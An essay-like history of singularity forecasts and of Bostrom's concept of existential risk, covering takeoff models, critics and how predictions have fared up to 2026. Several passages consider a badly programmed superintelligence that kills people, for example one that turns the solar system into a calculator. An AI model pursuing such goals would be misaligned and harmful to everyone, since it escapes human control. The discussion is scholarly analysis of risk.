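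Bostrom separated three claims that he thought Vinge had conflated: that technological progress becomes extremely fast (Verticality), that machines come to surpass us (Superintelligence), and that we cannot know what follows (Unpredictability). He took the first two seriously but doubted the third, which he called a mental block. If we could not anticipate anything about the world after the singularity, we would have no reason to try to make it go well. He thought we could predict, for example, that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also proposed the "track hypothesis", which holds that a superintelligence will have whatever values its creators give it, on purpose or by accident, and will be powerful enough to arrange matter to suit those values. On this view, the future has a limited number of tracks, one for each set of values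 that might win, and once events are on a track they will follow it to the end.

Max More had no doubt that machines would one day reach human-level intelligence, but he saw no reason why superintelligence should follow quickly. He argued that a faster mind is not necessarily a cleverer one, borrowing Vinge's own example of a dog that thinks very fast but still can't play chess. A fast human-level mind would also have to run experiments and wait for the results. He pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence, but cognitive scientists had not yet used theirs to produce anything higher.

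More also doubted how much a superintelligence could do once it existed. It would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, so it would mostly have to work at their pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work. He therefore expected "a Surge, not a Singularity".

The comparison with human scientists is weaker than it looks, since nobody can make a million copies of a good scientist or edit a scientist's brain as an experiment. More's economic argument is better, but it has an exception. He thought the physical world would slow a superintelligence down unless advanced nanotechnology and robotics already existed. Bostrom thought a superintelligence could quickly develop nanotechnology itself and use it to build what it needed, which would make More's exception the normal case.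 So they disagreed about whether a superintelligence could skip most of the slow experiments that engineers now need, and neither offered much evidence.

Sandberg was more concerned with who would benefit. He thought one small group might end up dominating everyone if a lead in one technology helped it get the next one first, and if knowledge spread too slowly for others to catch up. This would require a technology that no other technology could stop and that no one could hide from. Its owner would have to be far enough ahead to detect and prevent every rival project, and willing to use its power even if desperate opponents retaliated irrationally. The United States did not achieve this dominance with nuclear weapons. Sandberg thought it unlikely with superintelligence too, because there would be competing groups and early prototypes, and because a small group lacks the specialists to get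 far ahead in every field. He guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing indefinitely was between the population of a small nation and the whole world economy.

That guess assumes that specialists are people. A group that could copy an artificial specialist at will might be much smaller. Sandberg admitted that he had made few assumptions about ways of amplifying intelligence, and said it was not obvious whether they would spread power or concentrate it. He agreed with Bostrom about unpredictability. Damien Broderick, another contributor, quotes Sandberg's complaint that people close discussions by saying nobody can predict anything after the singularity, much as believers appeal to the will of God. Hanson made the same complaint and thought that our view of the future gradually becomes less clear. In *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, a follow-up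 debate, one participant added that we might be like ants to such intelligences and still predict some of what they do.

### Kurzweil's accelerating returns

Kurzweil sees the singularity as the result of a long trend, and he sets out its mathematics in a dialogue with More, *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002). Under what he calls the law of accelerating returns, each stage of technology provides better tools for building the next. He assumes that the computing power a given sum of money buys is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to that computing power. Knowledge then grows in proportion to the amount already there, which is exponential growth.

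He also reported that computing power had doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle, and every year by 2002. This growth is faster than exponential, and his two assumptions do not imply it. Something else would have to be growing as well, such as spending on research.

Kurzweil used such curves to predict that machines would reach the human level by 2029 and that the singularity would come in 2045. In *So what is the singularity?*, he says that machine intelligence will redesign itself in ever quicker cycles until unenhanced people can no longer keep up, and that the machine intelligence created in 2045 will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. His forecast therefore includes Good's intelligence explosion, but as the late stage of a smooth curve along which people merge with machines. *„Profetul” singularității*,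 a Romanian news report from Mediafax, notes that he kept both dates in his 2024 book.

One of Kurzweil's best-known claims, which *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes, is that the twenty-first century will bring "more like 20,000 years of progress". A "year of progress" here is what the world would achieve in a year at the rate of progress in 2000. If that rate doubles every decade, and each decade is counted at the rate it reaches by its end, the first decade supplies 10 × 2 years, the second 10 × 4, and the tenth 10 × 1,024, for a total of 20,460. But the rate is that high only at the end of each decade. Counting continuously gives about 14,800 years, half of which fall in the 2090s.

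On the same assumption, by 2025 the world should have been progressing more than five times as fast as in 2000, and should have packed about 67 years of progress into 25. Nobody has an agreed unit of progress, but an acceleration on that scale ought to show up somewhere. A reader of More's newsletter observed in 2025 that American productivity grew by 110 per cent between 1950 and 1985 but by only 79 per cent between 1985 and 2020. Someone, apparently More, replied and accepted that there was no trend towards faster economic growth and no sign yet that AI had changed this. Productivity statistics miss a good deal, including free digital services. Even so, Kurzweil has shown only that computing became exponentially cheaper, not that everything else in life speeds up with it.

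In the dialogue, More distinguished three meanings of "singularity": a horizon past which we can say nothing useful, a runaway by superintelligent machines that leaves people behind, and a surge, which is a historically brief but continuous passage from the human to the posthuman. He said he now expected a surge, so he had accepted the word he rejected in 1998 while keeping much the same view. Kurzweil replied that a surge was compatible with his own view, because exponential growth never becomes infinite and only looks that way to someone who cannot keep up.

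More and Kurzweil still disagreed about how much society could slow technological change. Max More thought that forecasters of the singularity ignored economics, politics and culture, and that a society might rebel against change. Kurzweil answered that two world wars and the Great Depression had barely disturbed his curves, and that laws and ethical objections were like stones in a river, which the water flows around. They were partly talking about different things. Kurzweil's curves track how much computing a dollar buys, while More was asking how long people and organisations take to make use of it. Computing power per dollar can rise quickly even if people and organisations are slow to use it.

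More would predict only that the singularity would come no earlier than 2020 and probably no later than 2100, with a best guess around the middle of the century. He worried more about people who treated the date as a promise of salvation. He noticed that some advocates of longer life neither exercised nor ate well because they counted on medicine to cure ageing in time. He called such people "Passive Singularitarians".

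More returned to the subject in 2025 with two essays in his newsletter, "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" in June and "The Non-Singular Singularity" in August. The first seems to make largely the same argument as in 1998. *Okay, here are the answers to your questions*, apparently a machine-written summary on a web forum and so a weak source, lists old business models, company structures, conflicting regulations and distrust of new technology among the brakes. In the second, going by a passage that a reader quotes, More distinguished accelerating change, an intelligence explosion and a prediction horizon, and asked whether we could keep accelerating change while avoiding the other two. In 1998 and 2002 he had mainly doubted that an explosion would happen, but now he was also asking whether people could prevent one.

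### When does growth become infinite?

Sandberg's 2010 survey, "An Overview of Models of Technological Singularity", listed nine meanings of the term and compared the mathematical models behind them. Two simple equations account for much of the difference between the models. Let x be the level of technology and k a constant.

In the first, dx/dt = kx, technology grows at a rate proportional to its present level. The solution is x = x₀e^(kt), where x₀ is the starting level. Every doubling takes the same time, and x is finite at every date. This growth follows from Kurzweil's two assumptions about knowledge and computing.

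In the second, dx/dt = kx², the growth rate is proportional to the square of the present level. The solution, x = x₀/(1 − kx₀t), becomes infinite when t reaches 1/(kx₀), because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes ten years, the second takes five and the third two and a half, so infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years. Any power above one gives an infinite result at a finite date. Sandberg concluded that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth in such models, and that extremely rapid growth becomes likely if minds can be copied like software.

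Nothing physical becomes infinite, so the second equation must fail before its date arrives. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* says that even if the whole Earth turned into solid uranium-235, a simple exponential would describe the explosion. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues found that an equation of the second kind fitted the history of world population very well and predicted an infinite population on 13 November 2026. But a curve that fits centuries of data can still be useless for forecasting if the process behind it changes. Population growth began to slow within about a decade of their paper, and the world is approaching that date with a little over eight billion people.

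*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds a condition that earlier models had neglected. Growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time, meaning the time one cycle of improvement takes, shrinks rapidly towards zero. If every new system needs at least a month of training and testing, growth can be faster than exponential but can't reach infinity at a finite date. More's frictions have the same effect because they set a minimum length for each cycle. The transition still might not be gentle, since ordinary exponential growth that doubled every month would overwhelm institutions well before anyone could tell it from a true singularity.

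Bostrom built his account of the intelligence explosion on a similar relation. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he wrote that the speed at which a system's intelligence grows equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. He classed a takeoff from human-level intelligence to superintelligence as slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes, hours or days.

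The crucial moment is the crossover, when the system begins to contribute more to its own improvement than people do. If people supply constant effort and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows linearly. After the crossover, effort rises with the system's intelligence, which gives Sandberg's first equation. If recalcitrance also falls as intelligence rises, the result is Sandberg's second equation. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one. However, his relation is close to a definition, and the forecast depends entirely on what one believes about recalcitrance.

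### The sceptics and the replies to them

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that there is too little evidence about recalcitrance to justify such a forecast. Harris, summarizing Thorstad's paper "Against the singularity hypothesis", lists several reasons for doubt. Researchers find the easy ideas first. A single component that is hard to improve can hold back all the others. Physical limits and costs eventually slow progress. Intelligence also seems to grow much more slowly than hardware. The number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but nobody thinks computers became more intelligent by the same factor.

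Thorstad also found a mistake in Bostrom's use of Moore's law. Bostrom had claimed that a roughly constant design effort doubled the capacity of computer systems every eighteen months, which would mean that the systems became easier to improve as they got better. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that the effort was far from constant, because the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

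This correction weakens Bostrom's argument less than it seems to. At a doubling every two years, chips improved about three-million-fold over that period, while research effort grew eighteenfold. Eighteen is roughly the fifth root of three million. So if machines did the research, and their research ability grew faster than the fifth root of their hardware's power, they would outpace the rising difficulty and progress would still accelerate. Thorstad would presumably reply that ability grows more slowly than that. He cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains.

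Whether growth is linear depends on the scale, however. Chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Nobody knows which scale suits the ability to do research. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* goes further and argues that without a single ordering of intelligence, it makes no sense to say that intelligence grows exponentially. This is a problem for Bostrom's equation, and equally for anyone who says that intelligence has grown slowly. Measuring how quickly machines can produce outputs such as chips or proofs would be less of a problem.

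Thorstad also criticises David Chalmers, who restates Good's argument in *The Singularity*. Chalmers assumes that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Thorstad replies that this may hold at some levels of intelligence and fail at others, but an intelligence explosion requires it to hold at every level.

One reader of Harris's summary cited growth models in which output accelerates without limit, even though ideas get harder to find, provided that AI can replace most human labour and that economic output can pay for more AI. A defender of Thorstad's paper answered that faster economic growth is different from machines becoming vastly more intelligent. Another reader thought that bottlenecks can be overcome, because engineers who run short of data can look for methods that need less of it. A third argued that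 humans must be close to the least intelligent creatures that could design something cleverer than themselves, so it would be odd if progress stopped just above us. The defender said that diminishing returns do not refute the singularity, but that people who predict something so extraordinary must give a strong argument for it, and he had not found one. That seems right about 2014, when almost nothing was known about machines doing research, but it becomes less decisive as people observe machines doing it.

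Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves challenged Kurzweil's timetable in "The Singularity Isn't Near" (2011). They argued that faster hardware is no use without software, and that to write software with human abilities we would first need a deep scientific understanding of human thought. They expected a "complexity brake", in which understanding the brain gets harder as it advances, because the more scientists learn, the more complicated the brain turns out to be. Kurzweil replied that the brain's design cannot be so complicated, since the whole human genome compresses to about 50 million bytes and the brain repeats its patterns many times. Allen and Greaves could reply that a small genome may still produce a brain that is very hard to understand.

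Later progress in AI matched neither side's expectations. Engineers made great advances by training large networks on enormous amounts of text, without understanding human thought or, in any detail, the networks themselves. The complexity brake does apply to neuroscience, but it did not stop these engineers. Kurzweil, too, had expected a different route. In 2002 he called it conservative to assume that scientists would have reverse-engineered the whole brain by 2029. In 2025 a large consortium published the wiring of just one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex.

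### The record so far

Good's forecast failed, because the twentieth century ended without an ultraintelligent machine. Vinge's thirty years ended in 2023, but he had also said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and 2030 has not yet passed. In his contribution to the 1998 symposium, Yudkowsky mentioned his T-shirts with the words "Singularity 2005", a date he called a target and not a prediction.

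Bostrom's hardware forecast fared better. In "How Long Before Superintelligence?" (1998) he multiplied the brain's hundred billion neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and about five bits per signal, and got roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second. Hans Moravec had estimated 10¹⁴ by scaling up from the retina. Bostrom expected the fastest supercomputers to pass the lower figure by about 2008 and the higher between about 2015 and 2024. They did so around 2005 and in 2018. He argued that superintelligence could arrive in the first third of the century, although in a later postscript he put the chance of it by 2033 at less than half. In 2018 no machine had anything like human-level general intelligence, so matching the brain's hardware was not enough. The paper had acknowledged this by treating software as a separate problem. Sandberg tended more to collect other people's forecasts.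 In 2011 he and Bostrom published a survey of people at an Oxford conference, whose median answer was an even chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2050.

Kurzweil has made far more predictions than the others. In 2010 he assessed 147 that he had made for 2009, mostly in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He judged 115 entirely correct and 12 essentially correct, meaning that they came true within a year or two, which gave a total of 86 per cent. He was still using that figure in 2026, according to the Russian news agency РИА Новости's *Ученый-гений предсказал точную дату конца человечества* (2026). But in 2012 Alex Knapp of *Forbes* looked at a dozen of the main predictions for 2009 and thought most of them inaccurate. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom and Sandberg at Oxford, split the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate them on a five-point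 scale. About 42 per cent of the ratings were true or weakly true. When he repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019, only about a quarter of the ratings were true or weakly true, and more than half were plainly false.

Armstrong's method is better because his volunteer markers had no stake in the result, though they were few and often disagreed. Many of the predictions are also vague enough for fair-minded people to score them differently. The ones with numbers are easier to judge. Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, and he expected a thousand-dollar computer to match it by 2019. Graphics cards at around that price performed between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴. The falling scores are also a reason to doubt his later dates, since his predictions seem to get worse as he looks further ahead.

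In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, $20,000 that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, with the money to go to a charity of the winner's choice. A machine passes the test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, if people who converse with it in writing cannot reliably tell it from a human. Under the terms of the bet, three judges each interview the computer and three humans for two hours apiece. The computer must fool at least two judges and rank as high for humanness as at least two of the humans. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported that people who chatted for five minutes with both a human and GPT-4.5 picked the machine as the human 73 per cent of the time. That is good evidence for Kurzweil's prediction, but a two-hour interview by a determined judge is a much harder test than a five-minute chat.

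The bet also requires less than the forecast. Kurzweil now defines human-level AI as a machine that can do everything a person can do, and by October 2026 nobody had convincingly shown one. In tests that ARC Prize published in September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that humans can solve completely. It scored 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's own memory-management features, so the software around the model may partly explain the lower score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues reported in July that they had given AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

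Forecasters disagree about when general AI will arrive. In July 2026 forecasters on Metaculus predicted the first general AI system for October 2032. The median expert in a June report by the Forecasting Research Institute said 2050, on a more demanding definition. The economist John Quiggin is more sceptical. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, Quiggin (2026) compares superhuman AI to fusion power, which always seems to be twenty years away. Kurzweil recalls that when he first predicted human-level AI by 2029, in 1999, experts at a Stanford conference thought it would take a century, but his date now looks only somewhat early.

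Max More has been less impressed by current systems. In January 2026 he, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and Natasha Vita-More met for an online debate, which Kurzweil opened, according to Vita-More. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) describes the event. More reportedly said there that language models were reaching the limits of scaling and had done nothing truly novel. The claim about scaling has not held up well as a forecast. Epoch AI, which tracks the best models on a combined index of capability, reported in September that the top score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. More could still be right in a narrower sense if the gains came from new training methods rather than from scale.

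The second half has fared worse. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check line by line. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors, and mathematicians will need time to decide how many of the rest are interesting. But a checked proof of something nobody had proved before is novel in the ordinary sense. Outside mathematics the evidence is more disputed. In September Anthropic announced that its model Claude had helped discover an enzyme system, but a group in Copenhagen told *The New York Times* that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

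Proving theorems does not yet amount to self-improvement, which Good's argument requires. An article from the University of Sydney argues that today's systems meet neither of the two conditions for Vinge's singularity, because they do not exceed human intelligence and cannot make themselves smarter. The second claim is becoming harder to defend as stated. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. The company's own models produced these ratings, and people still supervised the work. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that AI systems could come to contribute more to technological progress than all human researchers, even if the systems improved at half the present rate.

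More's point about friction has the best support in the recent evidence. In September 2026 MIT Sloan reported a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but the number of software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads. Writing code had sped up much more than the rest of the work, and in 1998 More expected superintelligence to meet the same kind of delay. But Bostrom's fast takeoff starts only after the crossover, and on Anthropic's own figures people were still leading about three-quarters of the work.

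## How did human extinction become a subject of study?

Technologies that could transform human life within decades might also cause human extinction. Scientists had studied one such danger before any of the four men was born. Before the first atomic test in 1945, Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the bomb, ordered a study of whether the explosion could set off a chain of nuclear reactions in the atmosphere. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, suggests that the resulting report may be the first quantitative assessment of a risk of human extinction. For the next forty years, most people who worried about the end of humanity feared nuclear war. The extropians had a longer list of dangers, much of which they took from Eric Drexler.

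### Drexler's replicators and Leslie's survey

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler imagined a molecular machine that copies itself in a thousand seconds. If every copy does the same, their number doubles 36 times in ten hours and passes 68 billion. Growth stops only when the machines run out of energy or raw materials, so the dangerous ones are those that can run on sunlight and materials found outdoors. Drexler warned that artificial bacteria of this kind could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, who quotes the passage in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000), preferred the term "global ecophagy", but most people knew the idea as "grey goo". Novels such as Michael Crichton's *Prey* (2002) brought it to a much larger public, as University of Toronto Magazine recounts.

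Drexler thought people could not slow invention, because competition drives it. According to Foresight International's review *Engines of Creation, Doubleday, New York, 1986*, he concluded that people must improve their foresight instead. He proposed "active shields", defensive machines that would hunt dangerous replicators as an immune system hunts germs. Artificial intelligence would help design them and give the defenders "the equivalent of a million-year lead in technology". In early 2001 John Marlow, a subscriber to the extropians' list, pointed out that such a shield would be useless unless its weapons were superior to all others, in which case whoever controlled it could also use it to rule everyone else.

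Drexler later played down the danger of an accident. According to *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), a Phys.org news report, he and Chris Phoenix published a paper in 2004 arguing that large-scale molecular manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines. Manufacturers would therefore have no reason to build anything that could replicate out of control. Drexler still thought that physics allowed runaway replicators, however, so the argument does not rule out someone building them maliciously.

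The Canadian philosopher John Leslie discussed a much wider range of dangers in *The End of the World* (1996), including war, pollution, disease, asteroids, nanotechnology, physics experiments and intelligent machines. He also counted some philosophical doctrines as dangers, because someone who thinks that only reducing misery matters might welcome extinction. Leslie put humanity's chance of surviving the next five centuries at perhaps 70 per cent.

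He also defended the doomsday argument, which the physicist Brandon Carter had devised. Roughly 100 billion people have been born so far. Suppose that humanity will end after either 200 billion births or 200 trillion, and that, given the dangers we know of, we put the probability of the early end at only 1 per cent. Suppose also that each of us should reason as if picked at random from everyone who will ever live. If humanity ends early, we were certain to be among the first 200 billion people, but if it ends late, the chance was only one in a thousand. By Bayes's theorem, the probability of the early end rises from 1 per cent to about 91 per cent. Almost all critics of the argument object to the assumption that we should reason as if picked at random. Bostrom thought that the reasoning might be sound in theory but that our situation does not meet some of its conditions.

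### Bostrom's definition

Bostrom gave a talk on these dangers at a Foresight Institute gathering in Palo Alto in April 2001, then put a longer version online. In a note to the institute's readers, *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he wondered whether it might become one of the institute's white papers. Instead, it appeared as *Existential Risks* (2002) in a journal that the World Transhumanist Association had founded.

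In the paper he sorts risks by scope, meaning how many people they affect, and by intensity, meaning how badly. Scope can be personal, local or global, and intensity can be endurable or terminal, so the grid has six boxes. Bostrom fills five of them with examples:

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | X |
| Local | Recession in a country | Genocide |
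| Personal | Your car is stolen | Death |

The X marks existential risks, which would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". "Earth-originating intelligent life" is broader than "humanity", so it would not in itself be a disaster if our descendants turned themselves into another species. The second half of the definition covers disasters that people survive but can never fully recover from.

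Permanence therefore matters more to the definition than suffering does. A world war fought with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, would fall outside it because humanity could eventually recover. Bostrom adds that an endurable risk may still be horrible, but he calls the worst catastrophes of the past "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", at least from the standpoint of humankind as a whole. Schuster and Woods, in *Endgame Philosophy*, object that this definition excludes genocide.

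Bostrom's third dimension is probability, by which he means the best estimate available at the time. He counts the first atomic bomb test as an existential risk because scientists then had some reason to think it might ignite the atmosphere, even though we now know it could not have. On this view, research can remove a risk just by changing what people know. The drawback is that a far-fetched scenario can stay on the list only because nobody has refuted it.

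### Why ordinary caution is not enough

People have learned to manage fires, car accidents and epidemics largely by suffering them. They see what went wrong, limit the damage and do better next time. Bostrom argues that this cannot work when nobody would survive the first error. We would have to foresee the danger and pay for protection before anyone had shown that we needed it. We also cannot trust our fears, since neither biological nor cultural evolution has shaped them in response to disasters on this scale.

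The argument is sound for the final disaster, but we may be able to learn from smaller ones. Bostrom mentions in a footnote that impacts by small meteors help astronomers to estimate the danger from large ones. We can learn from an outbreak of disease or a false alarm in a nuclear command centre in the same way. A technology that nobody has built may offer no smaller disasters to learn from, which would leave us with only foresight. Unfortunately, foresight also improves mainly by trial and error. Bostrom acknowledged part of this problem in 2013, when he warned that clumsy attempts at prevention could increase existential risk, since politicians might use speculative dangers to justify aggression or oppressive security services.

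His other argument, from economics, is that protection against extinction is a global public good, meaning that nobody can be excluded from it and one person's safety does not reduce another's. If a country with a twentieth of the world's people paid for a defence against asteroids, it would bear the whole cost but receive a twentieth of the benefit. A government that considers only its own citizens will therefore often decline, even if the defence would be worth far more to the world than it costs. In 2013 Bostrom added that even a world government would tend to spend too little, because future generations would gain the most and cannot pay anything.

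Asteroid defence needs only one willing country, but a ban on a dangerous technology may need all of them, because one laboratory that ignores it can undo everyone else's restraint. Bostrom therefore argued that if a state refused to control a technology that would probably let somebody destroy the biosphere, and persuasion had failed, other states should be ready to use force against it, even before it had attacked anyone. He wanted the intervention to be no larger than necessary and suggested compensating the country's people. But a government would have to start a war based on a forecast, and the paper offers little help in telling a sound forecast from a mistaken one.

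### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom divided existential risks into four classes. He took their names partly from T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper" and partly from the title of a book on general relativity.

A bang is a sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate, that wipes out intelligent life. For example, a terrorist could release a virus that spreads for a long time before anyone falls ill, then kills nearly everyone. Bostrom had reason to worry because Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive for mice had recently produced, by accident, a mousepox virus that killed every unprotected mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. They published the work openly.

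In a crunch, human life goes on but humanity permanently loses the chance to become posthuman. For example, civilisation might collapse after people had used up the coal, oil and minerals easiest to reach, so the survivors could never rebuild an industrial society. Bostrom thought crunches much less likely than bangs.

In a shriek, some kind of posthuman world comes about, but it contains only a narrow part of what would have been possible and desirable. Bostrom's example is an uploaded person who sets off an intelligence explosion in their own mind and soon far surpasses everyone else. If that person stopped others from uploading, the whole future might reflect one selfish individual's tastes. Bostrom thought shrieks had a substantial probability.

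In a whimper, which takes much longer, a posthuman civilisation gradually loses the things we value. Bostrom later described one example, competition among redesigned minds, in "The Future of Human Evolution". In another, which he borrowed from Robin Hanson, colonists race each other across space. Those who spend everything on launching more colonists win the most territory, until nobody is left who uses the resources for anything else. This might take millions of years, but Bostrom thought it a present concern because such a race might be impossible to stop once it had begun.

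Artificial intelligence is hard to place in this scheme. Bostrom lists a badly programmed superintelligence among the bangs because it might kill everyone. But the machine would be intelligent and have originated on Earth, so strictly speaking Earth-originating intelligent life would not have gone extinct. He also lists a flawed superintelligence among the shrieks, and discusses in a footnote whether a machine that merely held humanity back would count as a form of posthumanity. The problem arises because he wanted his definition to allow for worthy successors to our species, which requires some way to tell them from unworthy ones.

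### The ranking of the bangs

Bostrom ranked the bangs roughly by how likely he thought each was to cause extinction:

1. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology
2. Nuclear holocaust
3. The shutdown of a simulation in which we are living
4. Badly programmed superintelligence
5. A genetically engineered biological agent
6. Accidental misuse of nanotechnology
7. Something unforeseen
8. Physics disasters
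9. Naturally occurring disease
10. Asteroid or comet impact
11. Runaway global warming

Bostrom meant the order of his 2002 list of risks "more to provide a basis for further discussion than to make any firm assertions", but it still shows what he feared at the time. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first because he thought a destructive replicator would be considerably easier to build than a defence against it. Governments can watch for the rare isotopes and large plants that nuclear weapons require, but a maker of replicators would need neither. He also relied on physicist Mark Gubrud's 2000 conference paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, for the argument that two states with this technology would be less stable than two nuclear powers, because each would have strong reasons to build more weapons and, in a crisis, to strike first. Accidents with nanotechnology came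 sixth, because engineers could avoid self-replication or design machines that depended on a chemical not found in nature.

A nuclear war might leave survivors, and Bostrom admitted that its effects on the climate were uncertain, but he included it because nobody could be sure of survival. The next risk on his list follows from his simulation argument. Future civilisations might have enough computing power to run very many detailed simulations of their ancestors. If they did, most minds like ours would be simulated, and we would have to take seriously the possibility that ours are too. Whoever was running the simulation could switch it off. Bostrom thought that unless somebody refuted the argument, leaving this risk out would be intellectually dishonest. But the list is supposed to guide action, and it is hard to say what anyone should do about this risk. His example for superintelligence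 was a machine that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a calculator, killing the person who asked.

Bostrom's choice for first place has aged worst. By 2026 nobody had built a molecular assembler of the kind Drexler described, and chemists and biologists who work with molecules had mostly pursued other approaches. The danger could still come, and Bostrom gave no date for it. But his audience at the Foresight Institute had spent fifteen years discussing Drexler's machines, and his ranking seems to reflect their influence as well as the evidence.

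### Odds of disaster and a rule for action

Bostrom also estimated the overall probability of existential disaster. His "subjective opinion" was that setting it "lower than 25% would be misguided", and he thought the best estimate might be considerably higher. This figure covers all four classes, including futures in which billions of people go on living, though people often quote it as a forecast of extinction. He also gave no time limit, which makes the claim much milder than a 25 per cent risk in one century. In 2013 he described estimates of 10 to 20 per cent for the present century as fairly typical among people who had studied the question, and said that they relied heavily on subjective judgement.

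Bostrom thought that even a probability of about 1 per cent of existential disaster would deserve serious attention, because so much is at stake. He based a rule on this, which he called Maxipok: "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome". An okay outcome is "any outcome that avoids existential disaster". He presented Maxipok as a rule of thumb for people acting out of concern for humankind as a whole, and accepted that there are other moral aims. He contrasted it with maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Since some risk of extinction will always remain, the worst case is always extinction, and following maximin would mean enjoying ourselves while we can.

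A little algebra shows when maxipok is the right rule to follow. Let p be the probability of an okay outcome, V its value and D the value of a disaster. The expected value of the future is pV + (1 − p)D. A policy that raises p by a small amount d adds d(V − D). A policy that leaves p alone but improves the okay outcome by v adds pv. Someone following maxipok always chooses the first policy, which is right only if d(V − D) is larger than pv. Bostrom argues that V − D is so enormous that this is always true when v is an ordinary benefit.

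This argument works against a policy that would make people a little richer for a century, but it is less convincing against one that would make the whole long-term future slightly better, because if V is enormous, so is one per cent of it. When p is 0.8 and D is close to zero, making the okay outcome one per cent better is worth as much as raising its probability by 0.8 percentage points. Maxipok ignores such improvements because it treats every okay outcome alike. Maxipok also requires a line between an okay future and one whose potential has been "drastically" curtailed, and Bostrom doesn't say where that line falls.

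### What depended on transhumanism, and what was new

Anyone who does not want humanity to die out can agree that a bang is a danger. The other three classes depend on a particular idea of what humanity is for. A crunch is the permanent loss of the chance "to develop into posthumanity", and Bostrom includes the case in which the necessary technology proves too difficult. People might then live for a million years in peace and good health, wanting nothing else, and their history would still count as an existential disaster under his scheme. He inferred that we should not blame technology for the dangers it brings, because without it we would have no chance of avoiding existential disaster. This is true under his definition, but it gives someone who would be content with those million years no reason to change their mind.

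Bostrom went further in one passage, where he considered the view that a desirable future must include as many as possible of the many people then alive who wanted to become posthuman. On that view, even a perfectly smooth transition eighty years later would be a major existential risk, because nearly all of them would have died first, unless they had been cryonically frozen by then. He did not endorse the view, saying that it raised a profound problem about value which he would not try to solve. The following year, he took up the question of what would be lost through delay in "Astronomical Waste". The passage shows how easily transhumanists could move from opposing ageing to making claims about the fate of the species.

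Bostrom took most of his scenarios from other people and credited them. He refers readers to the first two chapters of Leslie's book for fuller discussion of several bangs, and to Drexler for the replicators and the shield. He cites an early paper by Yudkowsky on badly designed machines. Derek Parfit, an Oxford philosopher, had argued in 1984 that the difference between a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people and one that kills everyone is far greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent, because only killing everyone destroys all future generations. Leslie had treated extinction as a single subject with its own ethics before Bostrom did.

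Bostrom grouped extinction with other kinds of permanent failure, named the category "existential risk", and explained why our usual ways of handling risk fail for all of it. He also offered a rule for setting priorities and proposed policies. One of these was differential technological development, which means bringing protective technologies forward and holding dangerous ones back. The name may have mattered most in practice, because experts on viruses and experts on asteroids had little reason to talk to each other until they were told they were working on the same problem.

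### The revision of 2013

Bostrom complained in 2002 that scholars had written more about the habits of the dung fly than about existential risk. Six years later he and the astronomer Milan Ćirković edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an Oxford University Press collection in which specialists wrote about volcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers. The editors included disasters far short of extinction, counting any that killed ten million people or cost ten trillion dollars. This made room for experts on disasters who had no view on whether humanity would become posthuman. It also meant that the new field might shift towards dangers that are easier to study and much easier to recover from, as Bostrom warned in 2013.

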